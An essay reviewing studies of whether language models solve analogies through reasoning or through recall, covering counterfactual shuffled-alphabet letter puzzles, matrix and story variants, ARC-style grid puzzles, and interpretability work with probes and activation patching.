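GPT-3 may have solved letter-string analogies in 2023 by working out which letter follows which and applying that relation to the new string, or by relying on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet and similar puzzles online. These explanations predict different results when the alphabet changes. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term "counterfactual task" for a familiar task with one rule changed, and reported that models did substantially worse on such tasks than on the originals, though mostly better than chance.

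### One puzzle in two alphabets

In the ordinary alphabet, a simple puzzle is "abcd becomes abce; what does ijkl become?" The last letter moves on by one, so the answer is ijkm. Now suppose that the alphabet runs like this:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The same puzzle might read "xylk becomes xylw; what does tnjr become?"

1. In this alphabet w comes right after k, so the last letter has moved on by one.
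2. The target ends in r, and the letter after r is q.
3. The answer is tnjq.

Wrong answers can show which method a solver used. A solver that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will write tnjs, because s normally follows r, and one that copies the change literally will write tnjw. The relation is the same as in the ordinary puzzle, so a solver that uses it should do about equally well on both versions.

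A model could also fail because it hasn't taken in the new alphabet, which would tell us little about its ability to solve analogies. Researchers therefore add a comprehension check, in which they show the model the alphabet and ask which letter comes before or after r. A model that answers correctly has the fact it needs for step 2, so its failure must have another cause. The check doesn't cover step 1, in which the solver has to recognise, from k and w alone, that one follows the other.

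### Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) used the alphabet above to test the version of GPT-3 from the original study on the same six kinds of problem. They first circulated the commentary in 2023.

| Kind of problem | Example in the ordinary alphabet |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd becomes abcde |
| Successor | abcd becomes abce |
| Predecessor | bcde becomes acde |
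| Remove the repeated letter | abbcde becomes abcde |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe becomes abcde |
| Sort | adcbe becomes abcde |

They also doubled the interval between letters, so that abcd becomes abcf instead of abce. GPT-3 did 50 problems of each kind, and 121 students at the University of Washington did 18 problems each.

With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on extending, successors, predecessors and fixing. It stayed near its old level on removing and sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the puzzle. The students did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. Before testing any students, Hodel and West showed their GPT-3 results to Taylor Webb, the original study's first author, who expected people to find the altered problems much harder too.

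The design makes the cause of the drop hard to isolate. GPT-3 also did worse on most kinds of problem when only the interval changed, so the new alphabet can't account for the whole drop. To check whether GPT-3 understood the alphabet, Hodel and West gave it the same analogies with a new alphabet and the ordinary interval, rather than asking it for the next letter. They counted it as passing if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, which it did on every kind of problem except predecessors. This check was weak, because a model could lose two-thirds of its accuracy and still pass, which wouldn't clearly show that it understood the alphabet.

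### Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets

Melanie Mitchell, who had helped write Copycat, and Martha Lewis ran a more careful version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and kept the ordinary interval. They also made alphabets from symbols that aren't letters. They gave 14 problems each to 263 people online and compared their answers with those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

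The table gives the percentage of right answers across all the alphabets. The complications, such as double letters or reversed order, come from the 2023 study.

| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On problems without complications, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. The models' scores fell most on the symbol alphabets, though they were tested on only 40 simple problems there. Everyone did badly on harder problems even in the ordinary alphabet, so scores had less room to fall. On problems with one complication, GPT-3 seems close to people only because its score leaves out the symbol alphabets, which people also found much harder.

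Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by asking the models directly for the next and previous letters. Where letters had moved from their usual places, GPT-4 got the next letter right every time and the previous one 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 95% and 75%. GPT-3 got 82% of the next letters right, but OpenAI withdrew it before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on the previous ones. So GPT-4's errors on the analogies, at least, did not come from not knowing the letter order.

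People and the models also made different kinds of errors. Lewis and Mitchell sorted samples of about 160 wrong answers from each of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 184 from people. About 39% of the human errors followed some other rule that fits the example, such as replacing the last letter with a fixed one, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. The models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, a mistake that very few people made. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a memorized sequence overriding the one in the prompt.

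### Matrices with the blank moved

Lewis and Mitchell then tested the digit matrices, the strongest part of the case for GPT-3 because Webb and colleagues had invented the format. In the original matrices, the missing cell is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, so a solver might see [6 6 6], then [9 9 9], then [8 _ 8]. In another version, they kept the blank in place and replaced the digits with symbols. They gave each of 301 people ten problems of one type.

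| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Both models beat people on the original matrices but scored almost 30 points below them when the blank moved. GPT-4 identified the blank's position in all nine cases, so it could locate the cell to fill. GPT-3.5 identified it in six.

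Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected people or models, which is evidence against the idea that the models had memorised patterns of digits. Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out problems with rising or falling numbers, because the symbols have no order. The form of the task is a likelier cause of the models' difficulty when the blank is moved. A language model is trained to continue text, and when the blank comes last, the answer is the next thing in the text. A blank in the middle does not fit that training, although the rule behind the matrix is the same.

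### Stories in another order and other words

In each of the 18 story problems from the 2023 study, the test-taker chooses which of two stories is the better analogy to a third. Lewis and Mitchell found in Webb's data that GPT-4 had chosen correctly on 16 of the 18 when the right story came first, but on only 11 when it came second. In their own run the figures were 18 and 13. They also tested 245 people, who scored 78% in either order.

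GPT-4 scored 86% overall, higher than the human score, but on five of the 18 stories its answer changed with the order of the options, which has nothing to do with what causes what in a story. All five changes were in the same direction. That would happen by chance about one time in 16, which is weak evidence of bias on its own, but Webb's data had shown the same bias.

Lewis and Mitchell also suspected that solvers could use the wording as a shortcut. In one source story, a mule called Julius sees some pears, thinks they look rotten and wants to get some to find out. They are too high for him, and he is disappointed. In the right answer, a girl called Cindy thinks some records look bad, wants to buy them to test her hunch, and can't afford them. In the wrong answer, Cindy wants the records, finds them too expensive and then tells herself they are probably boring. The right answer follows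 the source almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it without considering causes.

They rewrote the right answers to remove the parallel sentences. GPT-4's score fell from 31 out of 36 (86%) to 26 (72%), and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Both seem to have relied a little on the wording, but the difference between the two drops is about two of GPT-4's answers, too few to show that GPT-4 relied on it more than people did.

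### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West and to *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell's shorter first paper on the alphabets. They circulated the reply in April 2024 and published it in *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025. They argue that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires converting letters into positions, which means counting precisely along a list. Language models were known to count badly, so the failures could come from counting rather than from an inability to map relations.

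To test this, they used Hodel and West's alphabet and a newer version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Two groups, of 99 and 97 people, did six problems each, one group with the ordinary interval and the other with the double one.

- GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right, far below people.
- GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code did somewhat better, but still worse than people.
- GPT-4 with code did about as well as people.
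- When the researchers told the code-running version not to run code, it fell back to 22.5%.

The last result is a good control because it ties the improvement to the code rather than to another difference between the two versions.

The first version of Webb and colleagues' reply includes an example of how the code helped. The puzzle was "qahv becomes qahm; what does kwbf become?" GPT-4 wrote code to find each letter's position, counting from zero, and got 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. It concluded that the last letter moves forward two places and the others stay the same. It applied this rule to kwbf and correctly answered kwbt. The researchers had not told it to use code or hinted that positions mattered.

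The training data for this version of GPT-4 ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West's puzzles became public, so the model might have seen them. Webb and colleagues tested it on a new alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well. Without code, an older version whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared did as badly as the newer one. Exposure to the puzzles in training is therefore not a plausible explanation for these results.

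The match between GPT-4 and people is rougher than it sounds. The errors listed in the first version of the reply add up to 50 out of 120 problems, so GPT-4's accuracy with code was about 58%. It got all 20 "fix the sequence" problems and 14 of the 20 sorting problems wrong. Many of these wrong answers follow a rule that also fits the example. If xklyw becomes xylkw, one can say that the letters are now in alphabetical order or that the second and fourth have changed places. GPT-4 also failed nine of the ten problems that extend a sequence by a double interval. In those nine, it assumed the interval was one instead of using code to measure it.

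### Whether counting explains the failures

The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from a separate test in which Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The letters were at most two positions apart in either direction, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

Lewis and Mitchell object that these puzzles don't require counting. A solver can see that n follows t without knowing that t is the ninth letter. It only needs to understand "next" and "previous" and apply them to the list in front of it, which GPT-4 could do nearly perfectly in their comprehension checks.

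The two findings look contradictory, but they test different steps. The comprehension check supplies a letter and a direction and asks for the neighbour. The distance test supplies two letters and asks for the relation between them. Solving the puzzle needs both, since the solver has to recognise the relation in xylk and xylw before applying it to tnjr. GPT-4 may have been able to apply "next" and unable to spot it. (The comparison is loose, because the tests used different versions of GPT-4, and Lewis and Mitchell left at least six letters in place while Hodel and West moved all 26.)

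If so, each side is partly right. GPT-4 did fail at a step that comes before the mapping, as Webb and colleagues say. But "counting" poorly describes the failure, which was not noticing that w stands next to k. Whether the step lies outside analogy depends on the theory. Gentner's rules take the relations as given, whereas Copycat has to find them.

Another study gives more reason to doubt the counting explanation. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave five very simple puzzles in each of three alphabets to 42 Dutch schoolchildren aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. The alphabets were the ordinary one, the Greek one and a list of 12 symbols. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

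| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models for the letters one and two places before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did well at this in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies was 22 points lower with the symbols than with the ordinary alphabet, so not knowing the order can't fully explain its drop. It might fully explain Llama's, since Llama had trouble with the symbols on both tasks. All the models could apply a rule such as "repeat the last letter" in any alphabet, as one would expect, since that rule doesn't depend on the order.

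Counting also can't explain the failures on the matrices or the stories, because solving a matrix with a moved blank or a story problem with reordered answers doesn't involve finding a letter's position. These results came after the first version of the reply, and the published version doesn't discuss them.

### Whether running code changes the test

The code converts the unfamiliar alphabet into whole numbers, a familiar sequence, and GPT-4 then solves a puzzle in which 12, 13, 14, 15 becomes 12, 13, 14, 17. Lewis and Mitchell think this defeats the purpose of the puzzles. They quote Hofstadter and Mitchell's rule that letter-string puzzles shouldn't depend on arithmetical facts about letters, because the puzzles were meant to isolate general ways of making analogies.

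Webb and colleagues reply that people also turn strange problems into familiar ones, and that doing so is close to the basic use of analogy. They have a point, since GPT-4 had to work out by itself that positions in the list mattered. Recalling a memorised answer or copying familiar strings would not have led it to write that code.

But the code does change what the experiment measures. It tests GPT-4 with a tool, and the tool did the one thing GPT-4 couldn't, which was to find the relation between two letters in an unfamiliar list. The result shows that the combined system can use the relation that makes the answer correct, but not that the network itself could represent "next" for an alphabet it had just been given. Webb and colleagues also didn't try the version with code on symbols, so we don't know how widely the method works.

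The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. The original claim was about zero-shot ability, and neither side has shown that GPT-3 or GPT-4 could reliably solve the analogies zero-shot in a reordered alphabet.

### What the human scores are for

Hodel and West point out that adults would beat children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason. So comparing a model's performance with people's doesn't prove that the model can or can't reason.

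Human scores can at least show whether an altered puzzle is harder in itself. People's scores barely fell on simple problems in reordered alphabets, so the changes added little difficulty and the models' drop needs another explanation. But people did much worse on symbol puzzles with a complication, and in Webb's experiment they did clearly worse with the double interval than with the ordinary one. On variants like these, a model's score may fall only because the puzzle is harder.

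The children in Stevenson's study scored about the same on the ordinary alphabet (62%) and on symbols (67%), while GPT-4o's score fell from 85% to 48%. A test that used only the ordinary alphabet would have made GPT-4o look like the better solver.

The comparison was unfair to the models in one respect, because people had time to look along the alphabet in front of them before answering. Stevenson and colleagues allowed the models ten tokens for an answer, and Lewis and Mitchell also took the immediate reply. People might also do worse if they had to answer at a glance. Lewis and Mitchell reasonably defend their method by pointing out that the 2023 claim was about simple prompts, but their results therefore describe models answering without working anything out. They left models trained to reason before answering for later work.

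### How far the failures persist

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these alphabet tests on the leading reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review from May, still bases its account of letter strings on Lewis and Mitchell's results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The later studies that exist mostly cover open-weight models, and they mostly agree with the earlier ones:

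- De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the original 2023 study with Mixtral-8x7B. The results for the matrices and stories held up, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings, even in the ordinary alphabet.
- In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters falls as more of the alphabet moves out of order.
- *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models largely solved successor puzzles in the ordinary alphabet after two worked examples. Predecessors remained hard. Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the last, unchanged letter correctly.

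The difference between successors and predecessors makes sense for systems trained to predict what comes next, because the alphabet appears in text far more often forwards than backwards.

Results also depend on the kind of puzzle. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) used analogies that connect the meanings of words with strings of symbols. The most advanced models matched people in several conditions, but distracting material and changes to the task affected models and people differently. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that only Claude 3, of three models, reached the human level on the part of this test that depends on word meanings.

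Webb and colleagues blamed poor counting, a weakness that has since almost disappeared from strong models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test in which six models got 80.3% right without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. If counting was the obstacle, today's reasoning models should solve puzzles in shuffled alphabets without running code. They probably do, given their progress on harder reasoning tasks, but this is a guess until somebody runs the test, which would be easy to do.

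Grid puzzles offer better evidence about recent models. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at its highest setting. People averaged 64%, but on a different set of puzzles. Judged by accuracy alone, the old claim that language models can't solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles is out of date.

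In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, looked at how models got their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. o3 got 77% right when it read the grids as numbers, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. Running code didn't help o3, though it had helped GPT-4 with the shuffled alphabet. The models also had to state the rule, and about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. The figure for people was about 7%, though the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the human rules.

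In one of these puzzles, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that occur least often and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the numbers were arbitrary labels for colours, so the rule could have failed with different labels. People wouldn't look for such a pattern in the colours they saw, and nobody has checked what rules they would find if they saw numbers.

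The opposite mismatch appeared when the models had to work from pictures. Using code, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so it sometimes found the rule and then failed to draw the answer. Accuracy can therefore understate as well as overstate what a model has worked out.

In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, which removes the worry that models had trained on the old ones. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models on ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

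A model that either found the rule or missed it entirely would get all ten grids right on about 63% of the puzzles. If its errors were spread at random over the grids, the figure would be about 1% (0.635 to the tenth power). The models' actual figure, below 24%, lies between the two. So on many puzzles, the models had something that worked for only some grids, such as an incomplete rule or a correct one that they applied unreliably. Their lowest scores were on puzzles about counting, order, and same and different. Even Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% of the counting grids right, which suggests that the counting problem Webb suspected persists to some extent in open-weight models of this size.

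## What measurements inside the model add

About a quarter of o3's correct answers on ConceptARC came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, so a model's explanation of an answer isn't a reliable record of how it got there. Suppose two models explain the pun about clubs for young people in the same words, but one is repeating an explanation it memorised in training, while the other has connected "clubs" with "only when kindness fails" and worked out that the clubs are heavy sticks. A tester who sees only their answers has to guess which altered jokes would tell the models apart. A researcher who can read and change the models' activations can look for the difference directly.

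Outsiders can take measurements inside a model only if its parameters are public, as with Meta's Llama, and such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

### What probes miss

The usual first tool is a probe, but a model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also stresses this basic limit.

A probe can also learn to produce the right answers itself, even if the model doesn't represent them. Bau (2026), a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compared this in a lecture to testing what a class knows about mathematics after handing out calculators. He credits John Hewitt with a remedy called the control task. The researcher gives every word a random label, such as category 37 for "cat" and category 15 for "dog", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are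 arbitrary, the model should not represent them. If the probe still scores near 100%, it has learned the labels itself, and its high score on the real question is little evidence of what the model represents. Simple probes are less prone to this than large ones.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the information is missing. Bau made this mistake with a network that he and a student had studied on the board game Othello. Their simple probes for whether each square held a black or a white piece were wrong about a quarter of the time. Another researcher then applied the same kind of probe to every other turn and got about 99% right. The network had recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which flips with each turn. Similarly, a probe for "this sentence is a pun" might fail on a model that represents both senses of the pun word.

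A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises the model's activations. To find out what information a model uses, researchers change these activations, most often by activation patching. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. A model reads "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and should continue with "linguist". A second text has "actor" instead of "linguist". The researcher runs the model on the actor text but inserts the activation from the linguist text at one word and one layer. If the model now answers "linguist", that activation helps determine the answer. In early layers the swap works at the word that differs between the texts, and in late layers it works at the final "the", so the information moves to the position where the model predicts the next word.

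### Ranking stories and sermons

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes could read about analogies with what models answered when asked. It used two tasks in which a solver ranks a set of candidate texts from most to least parallel to a given text, the anchor.

The candidates in the narrative task are short stories that people wrote to illustrate proverbs, such as "Slow and steady wins the race". Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Some of the wrong candidates resemble the anchor story in their setting or characters, so surface similarity alone shouldn't be enough to pick the right one.

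The rhetorical task uses 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked phrases built on the same pattern, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die" in translation. The solver gets one such phrase and ranks other phrases from the same sermon.

The main score is mean average precision. To compute it, go down the ranked list and stop at each correct candidate. At each stop, work out the share of candidates so far that are correct, and then average these shares:

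AP = (1/R) Σₖ P(k),

where R is the number of correct candidates, k runs over their positions in the list, and P(k) is the share of correct ones among the first k. If two of five candidates are correct and the solver puts them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The mean over all anchors is the final score, and 1 is perfect. A random order doesn't score zero. With 20 candidates it averages about 0.35 if five are correct and about 0.18 if only one is.

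McGovern and colleagues trained probes on activations from small Llama 3 models to rank the candidates. They also prompted Llama models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to score 20 candidates each.

| | Stories | Sermon phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on a small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
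| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance from the anchor only | not tested | 0.98 |

The small Llama models seem to have been guessing when prompted. On a second score, the chance that a model rates a correct candidate above a wrong one, they got between 45% and 49% on both tasks, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 and Claude got 89% on the stories.

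McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small models encode and use narrative analogy only weakly. Even that may be an overstatement, because the best probe improved by only 8% on an untrained method that ranks stories by how similar their activations are overall. We can't tell how far the probes' score of 0.35 is above chance, because they may have ranked a different mix of candidates than the prompted models did.

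GPT-5.2 and Claude clearly can do the task, but it may not require matching causes. In one analogous pair, an entrepreneur recalls early struggles and ends with "It made me better", while a village presenter meets obstacles that "made her stronger". Because both stories include an explicit moral, a solver can match the morals and ignore the events, much as GPT-4 may have relied on parallel sentences in the story about the mule and the pears.

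### A shortcut found in time

The most striking result in the table is on the sermons, where the probe scores 0.93 and the same small model scores 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model has knowledge it can't use on request. If that were right, tests that rely only on prompting would badly underrate small models.

But the researchers also ranked the phrases purely by their distance from the anchor in the sermon. This method uses no language model, and it scored 0.984, better than every probe. Combining the distance with the activations raised the score only to 0.9845. Augustine's parallel phrases usually follow one another, so in this collection the nearest phrase is nearly always a right answer.

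The probes could probably also detect how close phrases were to each other, because the researchers computed the activations from the whole sermon, and neighbouring phrases share much of their context. The prompted models couldn't, because the researchers gave them the candidates in random order so that position wouldn't reveal the answer. The gap may therefore exist only because the probes had this extra cue.

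The activations may still contain information about rhetorical form. To test this, researchers could choose wrong phrases that are just as close to the anchor as the right ones and see how much of the 0.93 remains. GPT-5.2 and Claude scored about 0.9 without knowing the distances, so the wording must contain enough information to solve the task.

### How a network can learn an analogy

Probes start from a finished model. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, instead trained very small networks from scratch on invented facts and followed how the ability to solve analogies developed. (A transformer is the type of network that nearly all language models use.)

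The invented world has two groups of ten entities. The first includes P, Q and R, and the second includes their counterparts p, q and r. The training facts state that P has one relation to Q and that Q has another to R. The same relations hold between p and q and between q and r. Other facts pair up counterparts, such as P with p, but the researchers hold back one pair in ten. The test is to name a counterpart from a held-back pair, such as Q's. Q itself doesn't resemble q, so the network has to use Q's relations to other entities, as a person does when matching the sun to the nucleus.

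The networks failed when the researchers used too few different relations to tell the entities apart. This suggests the networks weren't answering by elimination, which is possible with ten pairs and one missing but wouldn't depend on how many different relations there were.

The networks learned in three stages. They first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two of them (if Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, Alice is Carol's grandmother), and solved the analogies last. Minegishi and colleagues explain the last stage as follows:

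1. **Alignment:** training moves each entity's embedding, its initial list of numbers, closer to that of its counterpart. The researchers measured this by adding up the squared distances between counterparts. The total had already fallen a long way by the time the answers improved.
2. **Retrieval:** the question consists of the entity Q and a symbol f that means "counterpart of". A mechanism called attention, which lets one token draw on earlier ones, copies the information about Q to the position of f.
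3. **Addition:** the network adds the numbers for f to those for Q, and the sum lands near q.

The last step is the parallelogram rule for word analogies, with f as the step from one word to the other. For the rule to work, every counterpart has to lie in the same direction from its partner, so being close isn't enough. The researchers checked this separately and found that the direction of f grew more similar to the actual step from entity to counterpart as the answers improved.

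The ability to solve analogies was fragile. Networks with 64 numbers per token almost never acquired it, those with 128 or 256 often did, and those with 512 had more trouble. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, prevented networks from acquiring it but didn't stop them from chaining facts. Some networks acquired it and later lost it. Deeper networks also did badly until the researchers adjusted the learning rate. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee this skill, at least in networks this small.

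Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the account carries over to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by giving them a similar puzzle. These models hadn't trained on the invented world, so the prompt contained all the facts. At each layer the researchers read off which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Counterparts moved closer together in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. Results were similar for Llama models and for a set of analogies in ordinary language.

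This evidence is mostly correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and they leave patching to future work. Their invented world is also tidier than a real analogy. The relations are already labelled, the two groups match perfectly, and the symbol f marks when the network needs to find a counterpart. When the researchers broke some of the correspondences, performance fell steadily. In the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, GPT-4 seems to have failed because it didn't identify w as the letter next to k, and the invented world has no equivalent of that step.

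### Analogy by resemblance

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, analysed a different kind of analogy. If two things share one property and the first also has another, the second probably has it too. Their example has three facts to train on: pikas have feathers, finches have feathers, and a pika is a bird. The model should conclude that a finch is a bird. (A pika is in fact a small furry relative of the rabbit, but they measure only whether the model draws the conclusion.)

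They proved how this works in a simplified network with one attention step and one further layer:

1. "Pikas have" and "finches have" must both lead to "feathers", so training gives pikas and finches almost the same internal features.
2. Training on "a pika is a" then ties "bird" to those shared features.
3. The finch has the same features, so "a finch is a" also leads to "bird", although no training text contains that fact.

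The network draws the conclusion only if it learns what pikas and finches share before it learns that a pika is a bird. In the reverse order, it still learns every training fact. This is partly because the set-up changes only the last layer in the second phase of training. By then, the layer that could have learned to represent the two animals alike is frozen.

The same mechanism can explain a simple chain of reasoning. Suppose a leads to b, b leads to c, and the model has to get from a to c. If the training data also includes the trivial fact that b leads to b, then a and b both lead to b. Training therefore makes a and b alike, so the model links a to c as well.

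Xu and colleagues report that experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agree qualitatively with the theory. But if large models do reason this way, the result is mixed evidence that they understand analogies, because the mechanism relies on likeness and doesn't check whether feathers have anything to do with being a bird. Gentner's first rule is to drop this kind of shared attribute. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers analogies between pairs, such as "hand is to glove as foot is to sock", if each pair counts as one object, but their proof is about single entities. The networks of Minegishi and colleagues come closer to relational mapping because they match entities by their roles.

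### Variables inside a large model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their puzzles follow a pattern of repetition. For example, a puzzle might be "lamp tree lamp", "fish door fish", "cup shoe", and the answer is "cup".

The researchers found three kinds of attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Heads in early layers convert each word into an abstract variable according to whether it repeats, so that "lamp tree lamp" becomes something like A B A. Heads in the middle layers use these variables to predict that the next one is A. Heads in later layers look up which word A stands for in the current line and retrieve "cup". They also intervened on these heads, so their evidence is causal as well as correlational.

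This is the clearest case of a large model applying a relation regardless of the objects, since the middle step is the same for lamps, fish and cups. But that relation is sameness, one of the simplest. A model could have variables for "same" and still be unable to tell which letter comes next in an alphabet it has just read.

### Looking for a joke's second meaning

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study that locates a joke's second meaning in a model's activations or removes it. In an early study, *Can Pre-trained Language Models Understand Chinese Humor?* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues identified the words that most influenced older models' judgments of Chinese jokes. They found that people would consider only some of those words important.

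The closest current work is *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a demonstration project from Bau's Neural Mechanics course. It uses 205 sentences with a blank that either an ordinary word or a pun can fill. For example, "The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent" could end with "lawyer" or "suit". The table gives the percentage of answers that were puns for four Llama models. The first column covers all 205 sentences. The other two cover 50 sentences that models normally complete with the ordinary word, placed after two plain sentences in one column and two punning sentences in the other.

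| Parameters | All sentences | After plain sentences | After puns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 billion | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| 70 billion | 36 | 14 | 52 |
| 405 billion | 41 | 22 | 64 |

After two puns, the large models switched to "suit" and similar punning words far more often, so they must have had those words available all along. *Experiments*, a page from the same project, describes the jump between 8 and 70 billion parameters as a sharp transition, but it may be more gradual, because the project tested no model in between.

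A pun in the blank doesn't prove that the model found two meanings. Every model completed "The arctic navigator was great at parties because he knew how to break the" with "ice", though that is the likeliest word after "break the" in a sentence about parties, whatever the person's job. The change in the large models after two puns is better evidence, because "suit" became likelier even though the sentence about the tailor stayed the same. But these results concern only what the models wrote. The project lists searching for a representation of the pun and trying to switch it off as next steps.

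One way to do this is to look for a direction in the model's activations. *Representation Geometry*, a lesson from the Northeastern course, has students average the activations for 20 to 30 puns, subtract the average for as many other sentences, and test whether the difference separates new puns from new non-puns. *Steering*, another Northeastern lesson, explains how to add or subtract such a direction and see what the model writes. For puns, the difference will also include anything else that distinguishes the two sets of sentences, such as silly topics and stock openings like "Old bankers never die". The non-puns in PunnyPattern would be a good test of the method because they keep the stock patterns.

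Ready-made features have the same problem. Researchers can train a second network to break a model's activations into thousands of components, called features, and have a language model label each one from examples. On the website Neuronpedia, one GPT-2 feature is labelled both as puns or wordplay and as instances of the word "pun". A Gemma 2 feature with a label about humour makes words such as "joke", "humor" and "funny" more likely. It appears to represent the subject of comedy, which comes up in many texts that aren't funny, and a model could have it without ever finding a second meaning.

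### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to show that the model's activations contain the second reading of a joke and that its explanation depends on that reading. Two recent patching studies suggest how to do this and what to avoid.

In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a model continued a poem after the line "She wandered home alone into the dark". The researchers replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a version of the line that ended in "night", and the model wrote a next line ending in "light". Such swaps worked in Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more. But in this example the researchers made the swap in the model's first layer, where an activation reflects little more than the word itself, so it was almost the same as changing the text.

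Puns on a single spelling avoid this problem, because the word is identical under both readings. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports swapping activations between two contexts of the same ambiguous word in three models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Swaps in early layers had little effect, but swaps in late layers moved the predicted words towards those of the other context, even though the activations looked alike. A word's sense can therefore affect a model's predictions without being obvious in its activations.

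The pun about clubs would be a suitable test item. Language models read from left to right, so the activation at "clubs" can't reflect the reply, "Only when kindness fails". The place to look for the heavy sticks is the end of the reply. The experiment could go like this:

1. Collect ordinary sentences about clubs as groups and clubs as sticks, and train a simple probe to tell the senses apart at the end of each sentence. Include no jokes, so that the probe can't learn what jokes look like. Run a control task with random labels.
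2. Apply the probe to the pun and to a twin with the reply "Only when funding allows". The score for sticks should be higher in the pun. A similar probe for the sandwich sense should show no difference.
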